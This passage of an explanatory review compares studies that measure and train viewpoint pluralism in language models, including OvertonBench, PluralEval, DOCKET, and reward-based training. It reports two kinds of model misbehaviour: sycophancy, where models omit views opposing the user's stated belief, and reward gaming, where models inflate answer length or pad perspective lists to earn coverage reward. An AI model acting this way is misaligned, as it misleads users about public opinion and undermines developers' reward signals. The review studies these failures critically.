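| *Best of the eight answers for each viewpoint* | 0.687 | 0.768 | – | – |

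The average score was 0.39, so a typical answer covered about two viewpoints in five. Most of the differences between models could be due to chance. On the unweighted score, only Gemma's result was distinguishable from the average. The ranking also depended heavily on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the rest, while o4-mini went from first on the political questions to second last on the rest.

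The last three rows show hypothetical answers for comparison. Every model did better than an answer that covers just one viewpoint per question. But on the weighted score, seven of the eight did worse than an answer that satisfies only the largest group, so they must often have failed to satisfy that group. Even if a reader could pick the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint, almost a third of the viewpoints would remain uncovered. The true share is probably higher, because with eight answers, noise in the ratings is more likely to push at least one over the threshold.

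The human results describe an earlier generation of chatbots. The researchers later used a model judge to score GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro on the political questions. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored 0.33 and 0.35, slightly below o4-mini, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, below all the original models. The project's website lists eight assessed models.

### When one person is a viewpoint

The method allows groups of any size, including a single person, so a score of 0.39 doesn't mean that the models left out 61% of what Americans think. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, but those four made up only 6.8% of about 60 participants. That is about four people, so each viewpoint was apparently held by one person. A question about firing government workers produced 19 groups, more than an ordinary answer could represent well. Some of those groups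 may hold the same position and be separate only because their members happened to vote on different statements.

The small sample also misses real viewpoints. A viewpoint held by one American in 100 had less than a 50% chance of appearing among the roughly 60 people who received each question.

The threshold matters most for large groups. If seven of ten members rate an answer 5 and the other three rate it 1, the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as uncovered, although most people who hold it felt fully represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that varied ratings within large groups may explain why so many models fell below the largest-viewpoint baseline. When they tried thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the typical correlation with the original ranking (Kendall's τ) was 0.64, meaning about 5 of the 28 pairs of models swapped order.

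The study didn't include answers written by people, so it is unclear how close to 1 a skilled writer could score. The scores are therefore better for comparing answers to the same questions than for judging how much of public opinion a model leaves out.

### Is a neutral answer a pluralistic one?

The 15 political questions came from Model Slant, a study in which people compared pairs of answers and judged their political slant. This let the researchers compare pluralism with perceived neutrality for the seven models in both studies. Models that people saw as more neutral tended to have lower OvertonScores, with a correlation of −0.41. For example, o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions and was the second most slanted model in Model Slant's ranking.

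Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe this as a potential trade-off between neutrality and pluralism, but with only seven models, the evidence for one is very weak. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. If pluralism and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur more than a third of the time. One unusual model, such as o4-mini, could also account for much of the correlation.

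The argument that neutrality and pluralism are different doesn't depend on the correlation. Llama 4's call for a "balanced approach" to carbon emissions may sound neutral, but it represented very few people. An answer that sets out four left-wing positions and one right-wing position would look slanted but cover more viewpoints than a bland compromise.

This difference matters because developers can improve one without the other. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to articulate both sides of contentious issues, and that the model's answers showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3's. On OvertonBench, Llama 3.3 scored higher than Llama 4 on both sets of questions, with and without weighting. Neither model differed reliably from the average, so these scores don't show that reducing the lean made coverage worse, but there is no sign that it made coverage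 better. A test of whether a model presents "both sides" would also miss most of the disagreement on gun control, where participants held six positions.

### Viewpoints from real discussions

Surveys are expensive, so other researchers have built reference sets from existing discussions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) uses about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums, on economics, politics and everyday moral conflicts. Its method, PluralEval, uses a language model to split the comments in a thread into single opinions, group them and summarise each group as one viewpoint. The tested model then receives the original question and must list a given number of opinions, such as ten, that people might have. A model judge checks which of these match the thread's viewpoints, and the matches are used to measure both coverage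 and validity.

In PluralEval, models covered fewer viewpoints when the user mentioned their own belief, and they mainly left out viewpoints that opposed it. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. A resident who starts by saying that they love driving would therefore get fewer arguments for car-free streets, even after asking for a range of opinions. OvertonBench can't detect this problem because everyone in it rated the same answers.

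The user's belief also affected the models' estimates of what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two viewpoints had received more votes on Reddit. It was right 77.4% of the time when it didn't know the user's belief and 71.2% when it did. This could be more harmful than leaving out an argument, because users may think more people agree with them than actually do.

Mundada and colleagues link this sycophancy to preference training, but they tested only models that had already been through it, so they can't show that it is the cause. Their coverage figures are also probably too high. Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80%. In most of the other cases, the judge had wrongly counted an opinion as a match when it was on the same topic but subtly different. If the sample contained equal numbers of matches and non-matches, up to 40% of the judge's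 matches could have been wrong in this way. The researchers argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is equally lenient with all of them. But if some models write vaguer opinions than others, the comparisons would favour those models, because vague opinions are easier to match.

A peer reviewer of the paper objected that nobody had checked whether higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. The researchers replied that people could only judge this if they knew every viewpoint in the thread. This is a fair point about judging a whole answer, but OvertonBench avoids the problem because each participant answers only about their own view.

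### More claims, more coverage

*DOCKET* provides a harder test because it uses comments on US federal rules, which often make specific legal and technical points. It gave models 558 proposed rules, asked them how each should change, and compared the models' claims with more than 43,000 claims from real comments. It also tried giving the models seven personas, such as a union representative or an advocate, and pooling the results.

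| Model | Model's claims that a commenter also made (validity) | Commenters' claims that the model also made (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with personas | 21.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 with personas | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with personas | 32.5% | 45.6% |

Personas almost doubled GPT-4o mini's coverage score, but validity hardly changed. Coverage rose mostly because nearly all the models wrote three to six times as many claims with personas. About four in five of GPT-5's claims still matched nothing that a commenter had said.

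The same thing happened with the parts of a rule that the models discussed. The models commented on nearly every provision, so GPT-5 covered 95% of those that people had commented on. People had commented on 46% of all provisions and on 47% of the ones GPT-5 chose, so it did hardly better than picking provisions at random.

A claim with low validity can still be useful. A model might notice a legal problem that every commenter missed, and an agency would want to know about it. Commenters are also self-selected, so many Americans may believe something that no commenter said. The measure shows how well a model reproduces the debate that took place, not how good the model's advice is.

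The models missed some kinds of claims more than others. GPT-5 mini opposed proposals outright in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% of people's, and recommended modifying them in 85.9%, compared with 43.8%. It also rarely argued from experience. Between 65 and 82% of the models' writing styles and types of argument matched a real comment, a much higher share than for their claims. An official who judged these texts by their style could therefore easily overestimate how well they represent the public.

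### Covering topics without covering perspectives

An answer can mention every subject people care about and still express the same view of all of them. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured this with Goodreads reviews of 100 books. They sorted the sentences in people's reviews by aspect, such as plot or writing style, and counted how many sentences in each review fell under each aspect. They then used these counts to group each book's reviews into five "perspectives".

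Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the aspects when it wrote reviews as different personas, but only 34% of the perspectives. A separate set of human-written reviews covered 98% of the perspectives. Llama 3.1 8B covered 92% of the aspects and 38% of the perspectives. Both models mentioned almost everything that readers mention, but combined these points in much the same way each time.

These perspectives record which subjects a review dwells on rather than what it concludes, so they are not quite viewpoints in the sense of positions people hold. The researchers set the number of perspectives at five, and the grouping of sentences sometimes mixed praise and criticism of the same thing. Length might also matter, because if the program compares numbers of sentences, it could separate long reviews from short ones. A model whose reviews are all of similar length would then seem to have a single perspective.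 The gap is still a good reason to distrust tests that only check for topics. A chatbot could mention deliveries, safety and disabled access in every answer about car-free streets and always conclude that the streets should be closed to cars.

### What a model judge can be trusted with

Except for the human ratings in OvertonBench, these tests rely on programs to recognise viewpoints, and language models make systematic mistakes at this. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) collected 762 opinions for and against 100 claims from the debating website Kialo, and GPT-4o rewrote each opinion five times in the style of Reddit comments. Models then had to count the distinct opinions in a passage, match each text to its original opinion and tell which side a mixture of arguments favoured. They tended to count too many viewpoints and misread arguments that concede a point to the other side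 before disagreeing, such as "car-free streets are safer, but they would ruin local shops".

Both mistakes would distort a coverage test. A judge that counts too many viewpoints makes a repetitive answer look varied, and one that misreads concessions may count a rejected position as one the answer supports. GPT-4o wrote the test passages, so the results may not apply exactly to real discussions.

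Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an easier task. It received a participant's written opinion and their ratings of seven answers, and predicted their rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the participant's other seven ratings was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70, so the judge added little beyond those ratings.

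In principle, a judge that predicts individuals' ratings poorly can still rank models well. If it overestimates some people's ratings by a point and underestimates others' by a point, the errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of people. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and people's, which seems to show this.

But the 0.88 comes from a lenient test. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of the ranking was correct from the start. If the judge had placed the eighth model at random, the average correlation would still have been about 0.84. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking.

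Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked second to last on the political questions and the judge ranked first. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. Averaging can't remove this error, because the judge consistently overrated the same model. Averaging also helps little with viewpoints that only one or two people hold, where a single wrong prediction can decide whether the viewpoint counts as covered.

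The OvertonBench judge is therefore best suited to narrowing down a long list of models. Three of its top four models were also in people's top four. A developer with dozens of versions of one model could use it to discard the weakest and then ask people about the rest, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend. It is a poor way to decide which model is the most pluralistic, and even less suitable for telling a particular group that an answer represents them. DeliberationJudge, which was trained on people's ratings of summaries, has similar limits. The OvertonBench judge also needs each participant's ratings of other answers to the same question, so it can score a new model on a question that has already been surveyed, but a new question requires another survey.

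## Training one model to state several views

A typical answer in OvertonBench covered about two in five viewpoints. Community models and group procedures don't change the general model, but a developer can also retrain it so that its ordinary answers cover more viewpoints. Chat models already tend to give more than one side. Lake and colleagues found that chat training gathers several positions into one longer answer, and the instruction-tuned model in *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave a balanced list of perspectives on all 84 open-ended political prompts. Further training therefore has to add the positions that an answer with "both sides" leaves out.

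### Where the reference views come from

Fu and colleagues reward a model for each view from a reference list that it includes in its answer. They took the lists from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the values, rights and duties relevant to everyday situations. They turned each entry into a sentence such as "In the perspective of autonomy, people may choose how to spend their free time."

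Many of these sentences repeated one another. For example, a sentence about a property right and one about a moral duty not to steal can express the same argument. A program flagged similar pairs, and the language model Qwen3 14B judged each pair three times. It removed one of the two if it called them duplicates at least twice. More than half of the 31,028 situations contained a repeat. The researchers then dropped the situations with only one or two perspectives left. Qwen3 added perspectives to the 3,284 situations with three or four until each had five, and people reviewed and lightly edited the additions.

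Language models wrote what Fu and colleagues call human reference perspectives, and people checked them. Most of these perspectives are values rather than viewpoints, so an answer on car-free streets could match "accessibility" and "personal freedom" without mentioning that a fifth of residents want no change.

### Rewarding coverage and penalising repetition

Training has two stages. In the first, the small model learns to imitate 16,000 answers that Qwen3 14B wrote from the reference lists. Each answer lists the perspectives in one sentence each, followed by a prose summary for the reader. The second stage is reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations, with a program scoring the list in the model's answer.

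To score an answer, the program converts each sentence into an embedding and compares it with every reference. It hides words that come from the question, since they make unrelated sentences look alike. It accepts a pair only if each sentence is the other's best match and their similarity is at least 0.70. It then removes both and repeats the search, so two sentences about road safety can't both match the same reference. In a test with paraphrased references, which are easier to match than real answers, this method found all the correct pairs 94% of the time, compared with 82% for the best language model tested.

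The reward has three parts:

- **Coverage** earns 0.3 for matching any references at all, and another 0.3 at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the list, up to 1.5.
- **Uniqueness** earns 0.3 if every sentence makes a different point, 0.2 if more than 80% do and 0.1 if more than 60% do.
- **Format** earns up to 0.2 for following the template, minus 0.2 if the list contains near-duplicates. It can't fall below zero.

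Suppose the reference list for car-free streets has five entries and the model writes four answers.

| Answer | Coverage | Uniqueness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three sentences, all matched | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| B: the same three, plus a rewording of one | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| C: four sentences, all matched | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| D: the same four, plus eight different points not on the list | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

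The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt with one another. It makes C and D more probable because they score above the average of 1.75, and A and B less probable because they score below it. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Answer B loses 0.4 points for repetition, and this part of the reward turned out to be necessary. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, which the researchers describe as inflating length to collect coverage. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage also did harm, lowering the 3-billion-parameter model's coverage score on situations with five references from 54.6 to 43.7.

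### Trained models against prompts and modules

Fu and colleagues trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the original models and two larger ones, all prompted to give several perspectives. They also compared them with Modular Pluralism, using Qwen3 14B to combine the six community models' comments. The first column of scores shows the average probability, as a percentage, that an inference model estimates for an answer implying a reference perspective. The second shows results from a test on OvertonBench's 60 questions.

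| System | Reference perspectives | OvertonBench questions, new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompted | 24.1 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained | 43.9 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
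| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Even the smallest trained model scored higher on the reference perspectives than GPT-5.4 and the modular system. But the test situations come from the same dataset as the training situations, so the trained models had learned what kind of perspective to give. The other models were prompted for viewpoints "such as historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented", but the reference perspectives are mostly values, rights and duties. A paragraph on the history of video games, for example, would match none of the reference perspectives on whether to play them at work. Prompting the other models for values, rights and duties would have given a fairer baseline.

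The trained model's lead over Modular Pluralism also depends on the inference model. With one alternative inference model, the trained Qwen2.5 3B scored 43.1 to Modular Pluralism's 31.4 on situations with five references, but 25.8 to 26.0 on situations with ten. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe the advantage as consistent across inference models.

OvertonBench is a better test of what the models learned, because none of its questions were in the training data. All four trained models scored higher than their own prompted versions, but only by 0.03 to 0.09, much less than in the first test. This time GPT-5.4 scored higher than every trained model, and GPT-OSS came within 0.007 of the best of them. These results suggest that training helps a small model cover more views, but not that it works better than prompting a strong model.

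### A different question for the judge

Fu and colleagues argue that the prompt for OvertonBench's original judge favours answers that take one side, because it asks whether a user would feel that the whole response represents their view. They rewrote the prompt to ask whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's opinion. A rating of 4, the threshold for counting a group as covered, now requires a matching perspective that is "sufficiently prominent".

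This change is reasonable for Overton pluralism, which requires an answer to include each view, not to agree with each reader. Suppose an answer gives equal space to closing the streets, allowing exemptions and keeping current access. A driver might give it a 3 even though it states the driver's position in full, because the other two-thirds supports different positions. If everyone reacted this way, the answer would score zero despite covering all three positions.

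Some evidence suggests that people do react this way. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants evaluated AI answers on political issues. Approval was about 0.75 for answers written from a participant's own side and below 0.5 for those from the other side. Balanced answers from a GPT model scored 0.68 with one side and 0.69 with the other. Including opponents' arguments therefore seems to lower approval slightly, though approving of an answer isn't the same as feeling represented by it.

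The new scores can't be compared with the originals, because they measure whether a judge can find a user's view in an answer, while the original scores measured whether people felt represented. The trained Qwen3's 0.428 is higher than the score that people's ratings gave DeepSeek V3, the best of the original eight models, but this doesn't show that a model with 8 billion parameters now leads the benchmark. Fu and colleagues also used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller than the original Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their prompt doesn't include the participant's ratings of other answers, which supplied most of the original judge's accuracy.

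The scores in the table are comparable because the same judge scored every system. But no participants have answered the new question, so we don't know whether a 4 from this judge means a person would recognise their view. Running the new judge on the original eight models' answers would at least show how much the change of judge and prompt raises or lowers scores.

### Training for the worst-off group

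An earlier approach changes whose preferences the model is trained to satisfy. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that a single reward model learns mostly from the majority. In the paper's test with simulated users, such a model correctly predicted one group's choices 70% of the time when the two groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times larger.

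Their method first sorts the raters into groups:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle.

The main model then trains against all the reward models. At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward. This is the egalitarian criterion from the consensus experiments, applied during training instead of to finished drafts.

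Suppose 80% of raters want broad expansion of car-free streets and 20% need their cars. The model can give one of two answers.

| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average over all raters | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Expand with exemptions | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours broad expansion, and MaxMin-RLHF favours exemptions. Both groups find the exemptions answer acceptable, but it states only one position. A reader wouldn't learn that most people want broad expansion or that some want no change. MaxMin-RLHF would favour an answer that set out all three positions only if both groups scored it above 6.

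If the only two answers available were one-sided, one scoring 9 for the first group and 1 for the second and the other scoring the reverse, the method would choose each half the time. Both groups would then average 5, but each reader would still see only one view, and the 50/50 split wouldn't match the population's 80/20 split.

In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The method produced short, positive reviews, which satisfied both groups. These preferences are easier to combine than opposite positions on a policy. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played the users and judged the results. The trained model's answers beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60.0% by the other's. After ordinary training on groups of equal size, the figures were 56.0% and 52.0%. Poole-Dayan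 and colleagues point out that nobody had directly tested whether the method makes answers represent more views.

The method also works poorly for small minorities, which most need protection. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of raters before it came close to parity. A smaller group supplies too few comparisons to train its own reward model well. Their alternative uses everyone's ratings to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own ratings only to learn its priorities. It raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

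*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead varies each group's weight according to how well the model has served it so far. This rule gave the fairest results of those compared, but the test used a 2-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice survey questions, so it can't show how the rule affects written answers.

### Setting how often each view appears

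A developer can also train a model to express different views in different answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models came to favour that side by default and gradually lost the ability to answer from the other side, even when told to. They mostly failed to recognise which answer the other side would give. A little extra training on recognising both sides' answers restored this ability in Llama 3.1, from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its default opinion.

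Their remedy for one-sided defaults adds a penalty when the mix of views in a model's answers departs from a target that the developer sets. If ordinary preference training would give view $s$ a share $p(s)$, and the target is $q(s)$, the best policy gives it

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. Suppose ordinary training would produce answers for and against car-free streets in shares of 95 and 5%, and the target is 70/30. With $\alpha=0.5$, the result is about 87/13. Within each view, the penalty leaves the relative probabilities of the answers unchanged.

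Estimating the mix for every question would take too many samples, so Dierking and colleagues pool the answers to all questions that involve the same disagreement. A model could then meet the target by always supporting car-free streets and always opposing, say, speed cameras. In two preliminary tests with a version of Llama 3 8B, the model's mix of views moved closer to the target on one disagreement, but the model learned to favour one side of another. The tests did not compare the method with prompting or community models.

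### Longer answers, lists and false balance

After training, the summaries from Fu and colleagues' smaller models averaged 314 to 349 tokens, less than half the length of Modular Pluralism's answers (784) or GPT-OSS's (897). These figures exclude the list that the model writes first, which also takes time and computing power. The summaries are still long for someone with a quick question. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 327 tokens after training, about twice the 162 it averaged when just asked to analyse a topic in one paragraph.

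A more serious problem is that the reward doesn't penalize a model for listing extra viewpoints. In the worked example, answer D gets the same reward as answer C despite its eight extra points, because the reward counts coverage and ignores validity, the share of an answer's viewpoints that people hold. The uniqueness reward stops a model from padding its list with repeats, but the model can still add new points until it reaches the only limit on length, a cap of 8,000 tokens.

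Published examples from Fu and colleagues suggest that the models pad their lists of perspectives. For playing video games at work when there is no work to do, the model gives ten perspectives, including a right to privacy, but there are only five references, so at least half of the perspectives can't match one. For stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, the model gives 13 perspectives against ten references. Two of the 13, a right to property and a duty not to steal, make nearly the same argument, which is the kind of repetition the researchers had tried to remove from the data. Two examples can't show how common padding is, but measuring validity on the whole test set would.

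The same training could also produce false balance. Every situation in the data has at least five perspectives, because a language model added more where the original list had fewer. The model is therefore never trained on a question for which one answer is enough. In the video game example, its answer includes warnings about lost productivity and a duty to contribute to society, even though there is no work to do in the situation described. If a resident asked whether exhaust fumes damage people's lungs, a model trained this way might present a second side. Fu and colleagues didn't test their models separately on settled questions, so how often this happens is unknown.

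Developers could easily add factual questions, each with a single reference answer, to the training data. They could also subtract points for sentences that match no reference. This would discourage padding, but it would also penalize the model for stating a view missing from GPT-4's list, even if real people hold it.
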